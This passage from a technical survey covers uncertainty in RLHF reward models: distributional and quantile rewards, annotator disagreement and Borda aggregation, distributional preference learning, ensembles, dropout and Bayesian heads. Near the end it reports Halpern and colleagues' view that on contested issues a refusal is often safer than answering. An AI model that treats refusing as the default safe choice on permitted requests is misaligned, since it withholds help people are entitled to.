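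This helps to explain why the version trained with the sampled squared error ranked answers better, while the likelihood version represented uncertainty better, so Lou and colleagues used the likelihood version for their uncertainty experiments. URM's best-known benchmark score therefore comes from the squared-error version, whose loss pushes the spread towards zero.

Lou and colleagues describe URM's spread as aleatoric and measure epistemic uncertainty separately, by the disagreement among three URMs. *RewardUQ* also classifies models of this type as capturing aleatoric uncertainty. Yet URM's variance was larger on arithmetic questions, which Lou and colleagues used as a stand-in for unfamiliar data. This is encouraging, but the loss does not require the variance to grow on unfamiliar answers.

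Discarding answers with high variance made the remaining rankings more accurate, but Lou and colleagues report no calibration error for the spread. A simple check would be to count how many new ratings fall within one standard deviation of the mean, which should be about 68% if the normal distribution is right. Their measure of an answer's uncertainty is also crude because it adds the variances of all the attributes without the weights used for the reward. Disputed verbosity ratings can therefore make an answer look uncertain even if verbosity hardly affects its reward.

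A normal distribution has only one peak. If half the ratings of an answer are 0.2 and half are 0.8, a normal distribution fitted to them peaks at 0.5, a rating that nobody gave. In *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, Dorka (2024) instead estimated the quantiles of the ratings. In this example, the quantiles below 50% would lie near 0.2 and those above 50% near 0.8, so both peaks would remain visible.

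Dorka's model builds on a fixed reward model with eight billion parameters. For each of 19 attributes, such as truthfulness or code readability, it adds 19 linear predictors for the quantiles from 5% to 95%. These predictors use the same asymmetric loss as the correction for process reward models in the previous section. A second network takes only the prompt as input and assigns a weight to each attribute. It is trained on ordinary comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry loss on the mean of the final distribution.

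Each quantile of the final reward is the weighted sum of the attributes' quantiles at the same level. This assumes that the attributes move together, so an answer's lower helpfulness ratings coincide with its lower safety ratings. Suppose the ratings for both attributes split evenly between 0 and 1, and the attributes have equal weights. The final reward then also splits evenly between 0 and 1. If the attributes varied independently, half the rewards would be 0.5 and the variance would be half as large. The width of the final distribution therefore depends on an assumption that the ratings might not support.

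Dorka describes the spread as aleatoric, and tests ranking accuracy and the use of the distribution in policy training, but not calibration. Calibration would be easy to test by checking whether 10% of new ratings fall below the predicted 10% quantile. Dorka did not train on raw, conflicting annotations of the same answer, leaving that to future work. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) trained a classifier on such annotations from HelpSteer2 to predict how an answer's individual ratings divide among five levels. Its spread is directly aleatoric because the classifier is trained to match the distribution of annotators' ratings.

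### Learning the spread from comparisons alone

Many datasets lack ratings, which cost more to collect than comparisons. Distributional preference learning (2023), which the next section covers, and PURM (2025) both learn a spread from comparisons alone. Sun and colleagues built PURM on Llama-3.1-8B and trained it on four public preference datasets. It outputs a mean and the logarithm of a standard deviation for each answer, and its loss is the Gaussian likelihood derived above.

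Sun and colleagues argue that the standard deviation is a poor measure of doubt on its own, because an answer with a wide distribution is still easy to rank if its mean is far from all the others. They measure the overlap between two reward distributions with the Bhattacharyya coefficient:

overlap = √( 2s₁s₂ / (s₁² + s₂²) ) · exp( −(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(s₁² + s₂²)) )

The coefficient is 1 for identical distributions and approaches 0 as they separate. When the means are 2 apart, it is 0.88 if both standard deviations are 2, and 0.14 if both are 0.5. PURM's uncertainty about an answer is the average overlap between that answer's reward distribution and those of many other answers.

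This measure has two problems. The other answers mostly respond to different prompts, and comparisons within a prompt don't determine how its rewards relate to those of another prompt, so the overlap depends partly on arbitrary constants. The overlap can also fall as an answer's spread grows. For example, if all answers have the same mean and a standard deviation of 1, each answer's overlap is 1. Raising one answer's standard deviation to 10 lowers its overlap to 0.45, so it counts as less uncertain despite its much wider spread.

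Sun and colleagues tested the measure by reversing some of the training labels. The average overlap rose as the share of reversed labels approached half and fell beyond that, as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty should. The overlap was also higher on mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese than on ordinary chat. They interpret this as epistemic uncertainty.

Both results may simply reflect means that are closer together, which increases overlap even if the spreads don't change. Reversing half the labels removes any consistent preference, so the margins of a single-score model would shrink too. Similarly, a model that gives all Japanese answers similar rewards would show high overlap on them. PURM's likelihood lets it represent aleatoric uncertainty, but these tests are weak evidence that its spread also measures epistemic uncertainty.

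### Probabilities over a score scale

The ordinal probabilistic reward model (OPRM), from *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, needs no extra layer. A language model is prompted to rate one answer from 1 to 9. OPRM takes the model's next-word probabilities for the nine digits and rescales them to sum to one, which gives a distribution over the answer's score. The reward is the average of this distribution. As with the quantile model, the distribution can have several peaks.

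The loss is the negative logarithm of the chance that the chosen answer scores higher than the rejected one:

P(S⁺ > S⁻) = Σₖ P(S⁺ = k) · P(S⁻ < k)

Suppose the chosen answer scores 6 or 8 with equal probability, and the rejected answer scores 5 with probability 60% and 7 with probability 40%. A 6 is higher than the rejected answer's score 60% of the time, and an 8 always is, so the chosen answer has an 80% chance of scoring higher.

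Ties count against the model. If two answers are each equally likely to receive any score, the formula gives each a 44% chance of scoring higher and leaves an 11% chance of a tie. To get a preference probability, a developer has to divide the chance of a tie between the two answers.

Training moves the chosen answer's probability towards higher scores and the rejected answer's towards lower ones as long as the two distributions overlap. If each pair has a single label, a large network can therefore memorise the labels and separate the distributions completely, even where raters would disagree.

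Comparisons fix only the order of the scores, so a model that used only the scores from 3 to 7 could fit many comparisons as well as one that used the whole range. The paper also labels each answer "good", "normal" or "bad", mostly with an AI annotator, and assigns three scores to each label. Its region flooding tuning trains the model to place an answer's probability in the part of the scale assigned to its label. These labels play the same role as the thresholds of Fang and colleagues. On 200 answers that experts had picked as clearly good or bad, the tuned model's scores moved towards 7 to 9 for the good ones and 1 to 3 for the bad ones.

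The paper treats the variance of the scores as a measure of the model's confidence, and several peaks as a sign of disagreement among annotators. Only the disagreement is clearly aleatoric uncertainty. The loss doesn't separate confidence from disagreement, and it doesn't train the model to widen the distribution for an unfamiliar answer.

### Comparison with single-score models

The table compares each design with the closest single-score model in the same paper. The rows use different base models and training data, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The figures for Fang and colleagues come from a three-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer3.

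| Design | RewardBench accuracy | Closest single-score model |
|---|---|---|
| PURM (Sun and colleagues) | 84.2% | 82.9% |
| URM, likelihood loss (Lou and colleagues) | 91.7% | 92.0% |
| URM, sampled squared error (Lou and colleagues) | 92.9% | 92.0% |
| Quantile model (Dorka) | 91.2% | 90.8% |
| Gaussian model, no thresholds (Fang and colleagues) | 78.7% | 79.4% |
| Gaussian model, thresholds from an AI judge (Fang and colleagues) | 83.8% | 79.4% |

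OPRM with 32 billion parameters scored 91.3%. Replacing its loss with the Bradley–Terry loss on the same language model lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points across the paper's four benchmarks. The paper excludes RewardBench from one of its overall averages because of known contamination, so small differences in the table deserve little weight.

In these rows, learning a distribution changed accuracy by at most 1.3 points, except in the model with threshold labels. Some of the gains may have little to do with the spread. URM did best with the loss that discourages a spread, and Lou and colleagues suggest that the random noise in the sampled scores made the model more robust. Sun and colleagues got 84.8% by averaging five Bradley–Terry models, slightly more than with PURM, but this took five times the compute.

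There is less evidence on probabilities. Sun and colleagues report no ECE, but PURM's log loss on RewardBench was 0.468, compared with 0.492 for the Bradley–Terry model and 0.466 for the average of five. Fang and colleagues measured Brier scores on HelpSteer3 of 0.168 for the plain Gaussian model and 0.169 for the Bradley–Terry model. The similarity is unsurprising, since the Bradley–Terry model can express the same probability for any single pair with a suitable margin.

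With thresholds from the AI judge DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the Brier score fell to 0.141. Fang and colleagues attribute the improvement to identification, but the threshold labels also give the small reward model information from a much stronger model. A fairer test would give the Bradley–Terry model the same judge's verdicts. The gain also varied with the data. After training on another dataset, MultiPref, the model with these thresholds was 58.2% accurate on a second benchmark, PPE-Preference, slightly below the Bradley–Terry model's 59.3%.

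OPRM is the only one of these designs with a published ECE. On RewardBench answers, ECE was 26.7% for the original language model, 10.6% for OPRM and 5.2% after region flooding tuning. ECE here measures how well the model's probabilities for "good", "normal" and "bad" match labels that GPT-4o and people had checked. The tuning trains the model on the same three categories, and accuracy also rose from 81% to 91%, which by itself tends to lower ECE. The test doesn't measure the calibration of preference probabilities, so the 5.2% can't be compared with the pairwise errors of single-score models.

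## Can the spread represent disagreement among people?

A reward model receives only a prompt and an answer, but a rater's choice also depends on the rater's values, knowledge and reading of the instructions. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information hidden context. In their example, the hidden context is family income. Most customers of an assistant that helps students apply to college come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. A reward model trained on their choices gives grant information a low score, although some students can't afford college without the grant.

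The definition is broad. It also covers datasets that combine labels collected under different instructions, and random errors of judgement by a single rater.

### How a single score combines conflicting votes

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers.

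Suppose a user asks how to lose weight quickly before a wedding. One answer gives a crash diet, another gives a gradual plan, and a third only suggests seeing a doctor. Seventy percent of the raters rank the answers in that order. The other 30% know from experience how eating disorders can start and consider the crash diet harmful, so they rank the gradual plan first, the doctor second and the crash diet last.

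The crash diet's Borda count is 0.70, because 70% of raters prefer it to each alternative. The gradual plan gets 0.65, the average of 30% and 100%, and the doctor gets 0.15. The crash diet therefore receives the highest reward, even though 30% of raters find it harmful and nobody ranks the gradual plan last.

This follows from the training loss. At its minimum, the predicted probabilities that an answer beats each of the others must add up to the observed shares. A higher reward raises all of an answer's predicted probabilities, so the order of the rewards has to match the order of the Borda counts. For this example the best-fitting rewards are 0 for the crash diet, −0.16 for the gradual plan and −1.82 for the doctor:

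| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Crash diet or gradual plan | 70% | 54% |
| Crash diet or doctor | 70% | 86% |
| Gradual plan or doctor | 100% | 84% |

The crash diet's two predictions add up to 140%, the same total as its vote shares, but every prediction is wrong by 16 points. More data would not fix this, because no three scores could match all three vote shares.

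The Borda count can also protect a minority. If 40% of raters object to the crash diet, the gradual plan wins by 0.70 to 0.60, although a majority prefers the crash diet to each alternative. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists rejecting an option that beats every other head to head as a known failure of the rule, but in this case it avoids harm. The majority could still get the crash diet chosen by lying. If the 60% claim to prefer the doctor to the gradual plan, the counts become 0.60 for the crash diet, 0.50 for the doctor and 0.40 for the gradual plan. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can therefore gain by misreporting their preferences.

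Votes also leave out how much an answer matters to each person. Suppose raters compare an answer with an alternative worth 0 to everyone. If the answer is worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the rest, its average value is 1. If it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, its average value is −1, but the votes split evenly in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this example to prove that no method can always rank answers by average value from comparisons alone.

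*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that the exact Borda result assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to give every answer its own score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a proof by Ge and colleagues that a less flexible reward model, restricted to a linear function of fixed features, can rank one answer above another even when every voter prefers the second.

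The number of raters per comparison also matters. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF follows pairwise majorities when a single rater labels each comparison. But one rater's choice may differ from that of the population's majority.

### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning (DPL), which learns a distribution of rewards for each answer to describe how its value varies across hidden contexts. One version outputs a mean and a variance and uses the Thurstone likelihood from the previous section. The other version is categorical. It assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced rewards between 0 and 1, and counts a tie as half a win. It could give the crash diet a 70% chance of a high reward and a 30% chance of a reward near zero, a split that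 a normal distribution cannot represent.

The first test of DPL used artificial data. Each option was a number a between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 were worth a to everyone, while the rest were worth 2a to half the raters and nothing to the other half. An option at 0.9 therefore had an average value of 0.9 but the same Borda count as an option worth 0.4 to everyone. The single-score model closely followed the Borda count. DPL gave a wide distribution to the options above 0.8, where the hidden context mattered.

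To summarise a whole dataset, they calculate

r² = variance of the mean rewards / (variance of the mean rewards + average variance within an answer)

A low r² suggests that hidden context accounts for much of the variation in rewards.

The main experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues used Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Most of the harmlessness prompts in the original data are attempts to provoke harm, so a reader can tell from the prompts which instruction the raters were following. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instruction. When GPT-3.5 followed the original instruction, it agreed with the human label 63% of the time.

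They then trained Llama-2-7B reward models on the helpfulness labels, the harmlessness labels or both. The test set had 187 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, each with one safe and one harmful answer. In the "1% quantile" rows of the table, an answer's score is the value that its reward should exceed 99% of the time.

| Reward model | Labels | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
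|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, by 1% quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, by 1% quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from ranking answers by a low quantile. When the two DPL models ranked answers by the mean, both did worse than the single score. A harmful answer often had a higher mean but also a wider spread, because the two sets of labels conflicted. For example, a harmful answer with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 has a 1% quantile of about −1.8. A safe answer with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a 1% quantile of about −1.2, so it ranks higher.

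The mean-and-variance model improved on the single score by nine pairs out of only 187, which could easily be chance. The categorical model's improvement of 22 pairs is more convincing. These results concern only ranking, because Siththaranjan and colleagues did not train a policy on the rewards.

The r² was also lower on the combined labels than on either set alone. For the mean-and-variance model, it was 0.89 on helpfulness, 0.77 on harmlessness and 0.53 on both. For the categorical model, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Because the two models differ on the same data, a single r² is a poor measure of how much hidden context a dataset contains. Part of the difference may come from an extra term in the categorical model's loss that favours wider distributions.

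### Does the spread match real disagreement?

The conflict in that experiment came from two sets of instructions. *Diverging Preferences* used the individual labels behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to test whether reward models can detect disagreement between people who follow the same instructions. Raters clearly disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

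The researchers read samples of these pairs to find out why raters disagreed, and often found more than one reason per pair. The most common was length, which contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Ambiguous prompts contributed to 20% and 22%, and mistakes in the answers, which raters can miss or judge differently, to 14% and 24%. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to reflect taste or interpretation rather than carelessness.

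They then used AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, to measure how well each reward model could tell pairs with strong disagreement from pairs on which raters agreed. For the single-score model, the only indicator of disagreement was a small margin between the two scores, while the distributional models also had their spread.

| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
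|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Mean and variance, original DPL loss | 53.3% | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
| Mean and variance, revised loss | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Five-level classifier | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

Models trained with the original DPL loss detected disagreement only slightly better than chance, and their rankings were much less accurate. The revised loss also uses ties and the strength of each preference. It treats a reward difference below 0.5 as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong preference. These fixed limits set the unit of the reward scale, like the quality thresholds in the previous section. The revised loss also allows the two rewards to be correlated when many raters report a tie.

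Even with the best result, 0.65, the model ranks a disputed pair above an agreed one only about two times in three. That may be enough to find candidates for human review. The researchers used the classifier to pick the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. They found that 21 involved a dispute over whether to comply or refuse, and 8 were ambiguous. They give no figures for randomly chosen prompts, so it is unclear how much the classifier helped.

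More flexible distributions may represent disagreement better, because people's ratings of the same answer often fall into separate clusters. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that its learned distributions more often have several peaks when raters disagree or polarise.

### A set of reward functions that vote

Halpern and colleagues represent disagreement with several reward functions instead of a spread around each answer. Each function casts a weighted vote for the answer it scores higher, and the votes should match the raters' votes. For functions r₁ to r_k with weights α₁ to α_k that sum to one, the predicted share preferring y₁ is

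p̂(x, y₁, y₂) = Σ α_j · 1[ r_j(x, y₁) > r_j(x, y₂) ]

where the bracket counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. The set is ε-pairwise calibrated if the average squared difference between p̂ and the true share of raters is at most ε. At ε = 0 this is stricter than ordinary calibration, because the prediction has to be right for each pair.

In the weight-loss example, two functions with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 reproduce all three vote shares exactly. Each function ranks all the answers consistently, so the set also avoids the assumption that two answers' rewards vary independently.

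The main theorem shows that a small set of reward functions is enough to approximate how raters split, however many raters there are. The proof picks k raters at random and gives each one's reward function an equal vote. If a share p of all raters prefers the first answer, the expected squared error on that pair is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Eight functions can therefore reach an average squared error of 0.031, equivalent to a gap of 18 percentage points, and 25 functions can reach a gap of 10 points.

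The theorem shows that such a set exists but not how to find it, since nobody observes a rater's full reward function. Halpern and colleagues also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, even for a single prompt with known vote shares. Another of their theorems limits the total weight of functions that disagree with raters far more often than the best possible function does. This limit is weak when opinions vary widely. It rules out almost nothing on MultiPref, where an average of only 63% of raters side with the majority, so even the best function disagrees with a random rater at least 37% of the time.

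The method trains the functions one at a time, using the raters' vote shares as soft labels. Each new function learns to predict the error left by the earlier ones, and the method then refits all the weights. It needs no information about who the raters are or which groups they belong to.

They trained sets of eight functions, based on Llama-3-8B, on each of four datasets. Human raters labelled three of the datasets, and the labels for the fourth came from other models' scores. On new prompts, two to four functions were enough to beat the best possible single function, one that always votes for the majority's choice, and the gains tapered off at around six.

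A single ranking is a weak baseline for a claim about calibration. If 70% of raters prefer an answer, a function that always votes for it has a squared error of 0.09, but a Bradley–Terry model with a margin of 0.85 predicts about 70% and has almost no error. Halpern and colleagues did not compare their sets of functions with a single-score model trained on the same soft labels and evaluated on its predicted probabilities. Their results show that a few functions can reflect a split that one ranking cannot, but not that those functions predict votes better than a single-score model.

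The functions also don't necessarily correspond to real groups of people, because different mixtures of preferences can produce the same pairwise votes. Halpern and colleagues aim only to find a mixture that fits the votes.

### Disagreement, carelessness or missing data

Collecting more votes cannot distinguish firm but divided preferences from random picks. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves this for anonymous forced choices and works out exactly how much such votes leave undetermined. Suppose 70% of raters choose the first of two answers. It could be that 70% firmly prefer the first answer and 30% firmly prefer the other, or that only 40% prefer the first and the remaining 60% have no preference and picked at random.

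Two changes to data collection would help. An option to abstain shows how many raters have no preference. Asking the same rater twice shows how stable the preferences are. Saravanan and colleagues prove that

(rate at which two raters disagree) − (rate at which one rater contradicts their earlier choice) = τ/2

where τ measures lasting disagreement. On an evenly split pair, two raters disagree half the time. If no rater ever changes their choice, τ is 1. If raters contradict themselves half the time as well, τ is 0 and the split is pure noise.

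The proof assumes that a rater's two choices are independent given the rater's stable preferences. Raters who remember their first choice may repeat it, which would make a random choice look like a stable preference. A rater's temporary state could have the same effect if the rater makes both choices in one sitting. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that working conditions change a rater's state during annotation and distort the labels. Even if τ really is high, it may not reflect a conflict of values, because raters may consistently read the instructions differently from one another.

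Estimates of how much disagreement is error vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that noise in public preference datasets ranges from minor to nearly 50%. The higher figures are hard to reconcile with the manual review in *Diverging Preferences*, and an automatic estimate may count minority tastes as errors. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some raters have only a weak preference or form one during the task, so a label that isn't a mistake may still not reflect a settled view.

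DPL cannot separate these causes, because its definition of hidden context includes random error as well as differences in values. Siththaranjan and colleagues state that the spread should remain even with unlimited comparisons, so it is not meant to measure missing data. Like the designs in the previous section, DPL is not trained to widen the spread on unfamiliar answers.

### Lower scores or different answers

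Scoring contested answers lower makes most sense when some people could be seriously harmed. In the weight-loss example, scoring each answer by a low quantile of an accurate reward distribution would favour the gradual plan, which no rater finds harmful. A developer could use this method without knowing who is at risk or why.

The same rule can hurt a minority that needs something unpopular. Suppose grant information is worth 10 to the 20% of students who need it and −1 to the rest, while leaving it out is worth 0. Including it is better on average, with a mean value of 1.2, but its 1% quantile is −1, so a cautious developer would leave it out. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation makes this worse, because its 1% quantile is about −9, a far greater loss than any student would suffer. The rule would also penalize poems, jokes and unusually short answers, where disagreement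 does little harm.

For matters of taste, it seems better to give different users different answers. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) builds on a method that learns a few shared reward functions and represents each person's preferences as a mixture of them. Halpern and colleagues suggest training a policy for each of their reward functions. A developer could then show users several answers, choose the policy that fits a user's stated preferences, or pick a policy at random with probability proportional to its weight.

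Random selection keeps the range of answers close to the range of opinion, but the choice doesn't depend on who is asking. It would give the crash diet to 70% of users, including 70% of those at risk of an eating disorder. Matching answers to users avoids this only if the system has the relevant facts about them. Halpern and colleagues also warn that extreme personalisation can create echo chambers, which is one reason they prefer a small set of functions. On highly contested or sensitive issues, they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than reflecting the population's views.

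When the prompt is ambiguous, the policy could ask what the user wants. Current evaluation methods may discourage this. In *Diverging Preferences*, a language model used as a judge scored answers that covered several interpretations at 8.48 out of 10 on average, and clarifying questions at 6.94.

Saravanan and colleagues turn these choices into a rule for each pair. If many raters abstain, the system should ask for more information or decline to choose. If few abstain, it should personalise when lasting disagreement is high and otherwise treat the disagreement as noise. In simulations, the rule worked reliably only with both repeated choices and an option to abstain. The simulations used 512 ordinary votes per pair, whereas MultiPref has four.

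## How can a reward model estimate its own ignorance?

Training does not make the spreads described in the last two sections widen on unfamiliar answers, so developers need another way to estimate epistemic uncertainty. They find several reward models that fit the training data about equally well, then measure how much the models' scores for a new answer differ.

### Training several reward models

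The most common method is an ensemble. A developer trains K reward models on the same task, uses their average score as the reward, and uses the standard deviation between them as the doubt:

r̄ = (1/K) Σ r_k and u = √( Σ (r_k − r̄)² / (K − 1) )

Suppose five reward models in an ensemble score an English answer 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8, and a Swahili answer 2.0, 0.5, −1.0, 3.0 and 0.5. Both answers have an average reward of 1.0, but the standard deviation, used here as the estimate of uncertainty, is 0.16 for the English answer and 1.5 for the Swahili one.

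The members of an ensemble have to differ in some way, or they would all give the same score. Gleave and Irving started each member from a copy of one pretrained language model and gave it a new final layer with random weights. For each member, they also weighted every comparison by either 2 or 0, with equal probability, so each member learned from a different set of roughly half the comparisons.

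Separate reward models use a lot of memory and computation. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), one reward model based on Gemma-2B takes up 9.34 GB, and ten take up about 90 GB. A smaller version freezes the language model and trains ten final layers, or heads, on its features. This still takes up about 9.34 GB, because the ten heads have only 20,480 weights in total. The language model also processes each answer only once.

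Low-rank adapters (LoRA) let each member of an ensemble learn its own features without training a full set of weights. They leave each large weight matrix frozen and add the product of two thin matrices to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 weights instead of 16.8 million. Each member still needs its own pass through the network.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) uses an epistemic neural network, which takes a whole number from 0 to 100 as an extra input. Zero gives the ordinary single score, and each other number gives a different version of the reward. The added components are small compared with the original model, which has nine billion parameters.

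Ensemble members that need little compute are useful because they make larger ensembles practical, and a standard deviation estimated from only a few scores is very imprecise. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five members, the estimated variance has a relative error of about 71%. The same formula, √(2/(K − 1)) for K members, gives about 32% with twenty. If a five-member ensemble's scores have a standard deviation of 1.0 for one answer and 1.3 for another, the difference means little.

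Qiao and colleagues weight the members of a process reward ensemble by how well their predictions fit new data, rather than equally, as is usual. Suppose a language model continues a partial solution 16 times and succeeds 8 times. One member predicted a 50% chance of success and another predicted 80%. The observed result is about 36 times as likely under the first prediction, so if the two members started with equal weights, the first now gets about 97% of their combined weight. A small network then learns to predict such weights for problems without sampled continuations.

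### Removing each member's own constant

Before comparing the members' scores, a developer has to put them on a common zero point. The arbitrary constant that Bradley–Terry training leaves in each prompt's rewards can differ from member to member. Suppose three members score the Ramaphosa and Zuma answers as follows:

| Member | Ramaphosa | Zuma | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.10 | 1.25 | 0.85 |
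| 2 | 5.10 | 4.25 | 0.85 |
| 3 | −0.90 | −1.75 | 0.85 |

All three ensemble members predict that 70% of raters prefer the Ramaphosa answer, yet the standard deviation of its reward across them is 3. The lowest of the three scores is equally uninformative because it always comes from member 3.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, deal with this by adding a penalty to the training loss:

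η · ( r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻) )²

where η is a small positive number. The penalty is zero when the two rewards in a pair sum to zero. Fully centred, every member in the example would score the answers 0.425 and −0.425, and the doubt would be zero, as it should be. *RewardUQ* calls this step crucial and often overlooked, although its own search for the best settings dropped the penalty for head ensembles on three of the ten starting models.

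The penalty applies only to training pairs, so the constants can still diverge on unfamiliar prompts. A developer who only needs to compare two answers can avoid this problem by measuring the standard deviation of the margin, because the constants cancel when one score is subtracted from the other.

*Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) measured how much both rewards and margins varied across an ensemble of ten reward models. The median variance of the reward for a chosen answer was above 3.81 on every dataset. The members could have differed this much just by adding different constants to their rewards, but the margins between chosen and rejected answers also varied, and constants cancel out of a margin. The paper interprets this as real disagreement about preferences. Some of it may be disagreement only about how strong a preference is, since two members with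 margins of 1 and 3 favour the same answer.

### Leaving dropout on

Dropout is a training technique that sets a random selection of a network's features to zero at each step, so that the network does not rely too heavily on any one of them. Developers normally switch it off after training. If they leave it on, each random selection, or mask, gives a slightly different score, so running a single trained model with many masks produces an ensemble of scores.

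*RewardUQ* tests a version without a separate reward model. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons directly. Rearranging the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives the reward that the trained policy implies:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + a constant for the prompt

*RewardUQ* applies 20 masks just before the layer that produces the next word, computes this reward once with each mask, and takes the mean and standard deviation of the 20 results.

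The spread of a dropout ensemble's scores depends heavily on the dropout rate, which the developer chooses. For example, two features in a linear head might contribute 2 and −1 to an answer's reward. If each feature is dropped with probability p, and the remaining ones are scaled up to compensate, the standard deviation across masks is √(5p/(1 − p)). That is 0.75 at a dropout rate of 10% and 0.22 at 1%. The formula does not include the number of training comparisons, so the spread need not shrink as the model trains on more of them. *RewardUQ* chose among rates of 1%, 5% and 10% by testing them on held-out comparisons.

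### A Bayesian linear head

For a linear head, a developer can calculate the doubt without training or sampling several models. The frozen language model turns an answer into a list of features, z, and the reward is the weighted sum θᵀz. The method starts from a prior belief that the weights θ are probably near zero. It then uses the Laplace approximation, which finds the best-fitting weights and places a normal distribution around them. The distribution is narrow in directions where changing the weights would make the training data much less likely. The resulting standard deviation of the reward is

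u = √( zᵀ H⁻¹ z ), with H = Σ w (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI

H measures how much information the comparisons provide about each direction in feature space. Each comparison adds information only along the difference between its two answers' features. λ sets the strength of the prior. The weight w equals p(1 − p), where p is the predicted preference probability, so a comparison counts most when the prediction was uncertain, with p near 0.5.

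For example, suppose z has two features, which measure how detailed an answer is and how much code it contains. The training data contain 100 pairs of answers without code, and in each pair one answer is one unit more detailed than the other. With λ = 1 and every w set to 1, H has 101 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so u = √(z₁²/101 + z₂²). The last column of the table adds 24 pairs whose answers differ by one unit of code.

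| Answer | Features z | Doubt after 100 prose pairs | Doubt after 24 more code pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed prose | (1, 0) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Some code | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Twice as much code | (0, 2) | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| Detail and some code | (1, 1) | 1.00 | 0.22 |

The reward model's uncertainty is ten times as high in the direction that the prose pairs did not cover, and it grows with distance along that direction. Adding 24 relevant pairs cuts it by 80%, while adding ten thousand more prose pairs would not reduce it.

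The same example shows why head ensembles need random starting weights. Training an ordinary linear head on prose pairs doesn't change its weight for code. If every head started at zero, their weights for code would all stay at zero, and the estimated uncertainty about code would be zero too. *RewardUQ* adds a penalty that keeps each head near its own random starting point, which preserves some disagreement where data are missing.

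Doubt about single answers can also overstate the doubt about a comparison. Take two answers with features (1, 1) and (0, 1), which contain the same amount of code. Before the code pairs arrive, each has a doubt of about 1. Their difference is (1, 0), so the doubt about the margin is only 0.10. If the margin is 0.85 and the developer extends an interval by half the doubt on either side of each reward, the intervals overlap. *RewardUQ* would count this as an unconfident prediction, even though the margin is large compared with the doubt about it.

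The Bayesian head also takes little compute. Hahami and colleagues note that it needs only one pass through the language model and one matrix multiplication. *RewardUQ* simplifies it by setting every w to 1, which lets a developer add new comparisons to H without recomputing the old terms. But the original weight, p(1 − p), is at most 0.25, so setting it to 1 overweights every comparison by a factor of at least four, and by about a hundred where the model predicts 99%. The resulting uncertainty estimate can show which answers lie outside the data, but its size is not a reliable standard deviation.

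Some methods extend the uncertainty estimate beyond the last layer. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* describes one that applies the Laplace approximation to low-rank adapters, so the estimate includes uncertainty about some of the weights that produce the features.

### The Bayesian non-negative reward model

Duan and colleagues also put a distribution on the final weights, but they train the features at the same time. Their Bayesian non-negative reward model describes each answer by a list of factor strengths, θ, and gives each factor a weight, Φ, that is the same for all answers. The reward is θᵀΦ. Neither list can contain negative numbers, so a factor can raise a reward but never lower it. With strengths of 2, 0 and 1 and weights of 0.5, 0.8 and 0, the reward is 1.0, and the third factor has no effect at any strength because its weight is 0.

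The prior distributions favour values near zero. Ideally, each answer then activates only a few factors, and the model gives almost no weight to misleading ones such as length. The spread of θ represents ambiguity in preferences, and the spread of Φ represents the model's ignorance. The exact distributions are too hard to compute, so a language model predicts an approximate distribution of θ for each answer. Training maximises the fit to the comparisons minus a KL penalty for departing from the priors.

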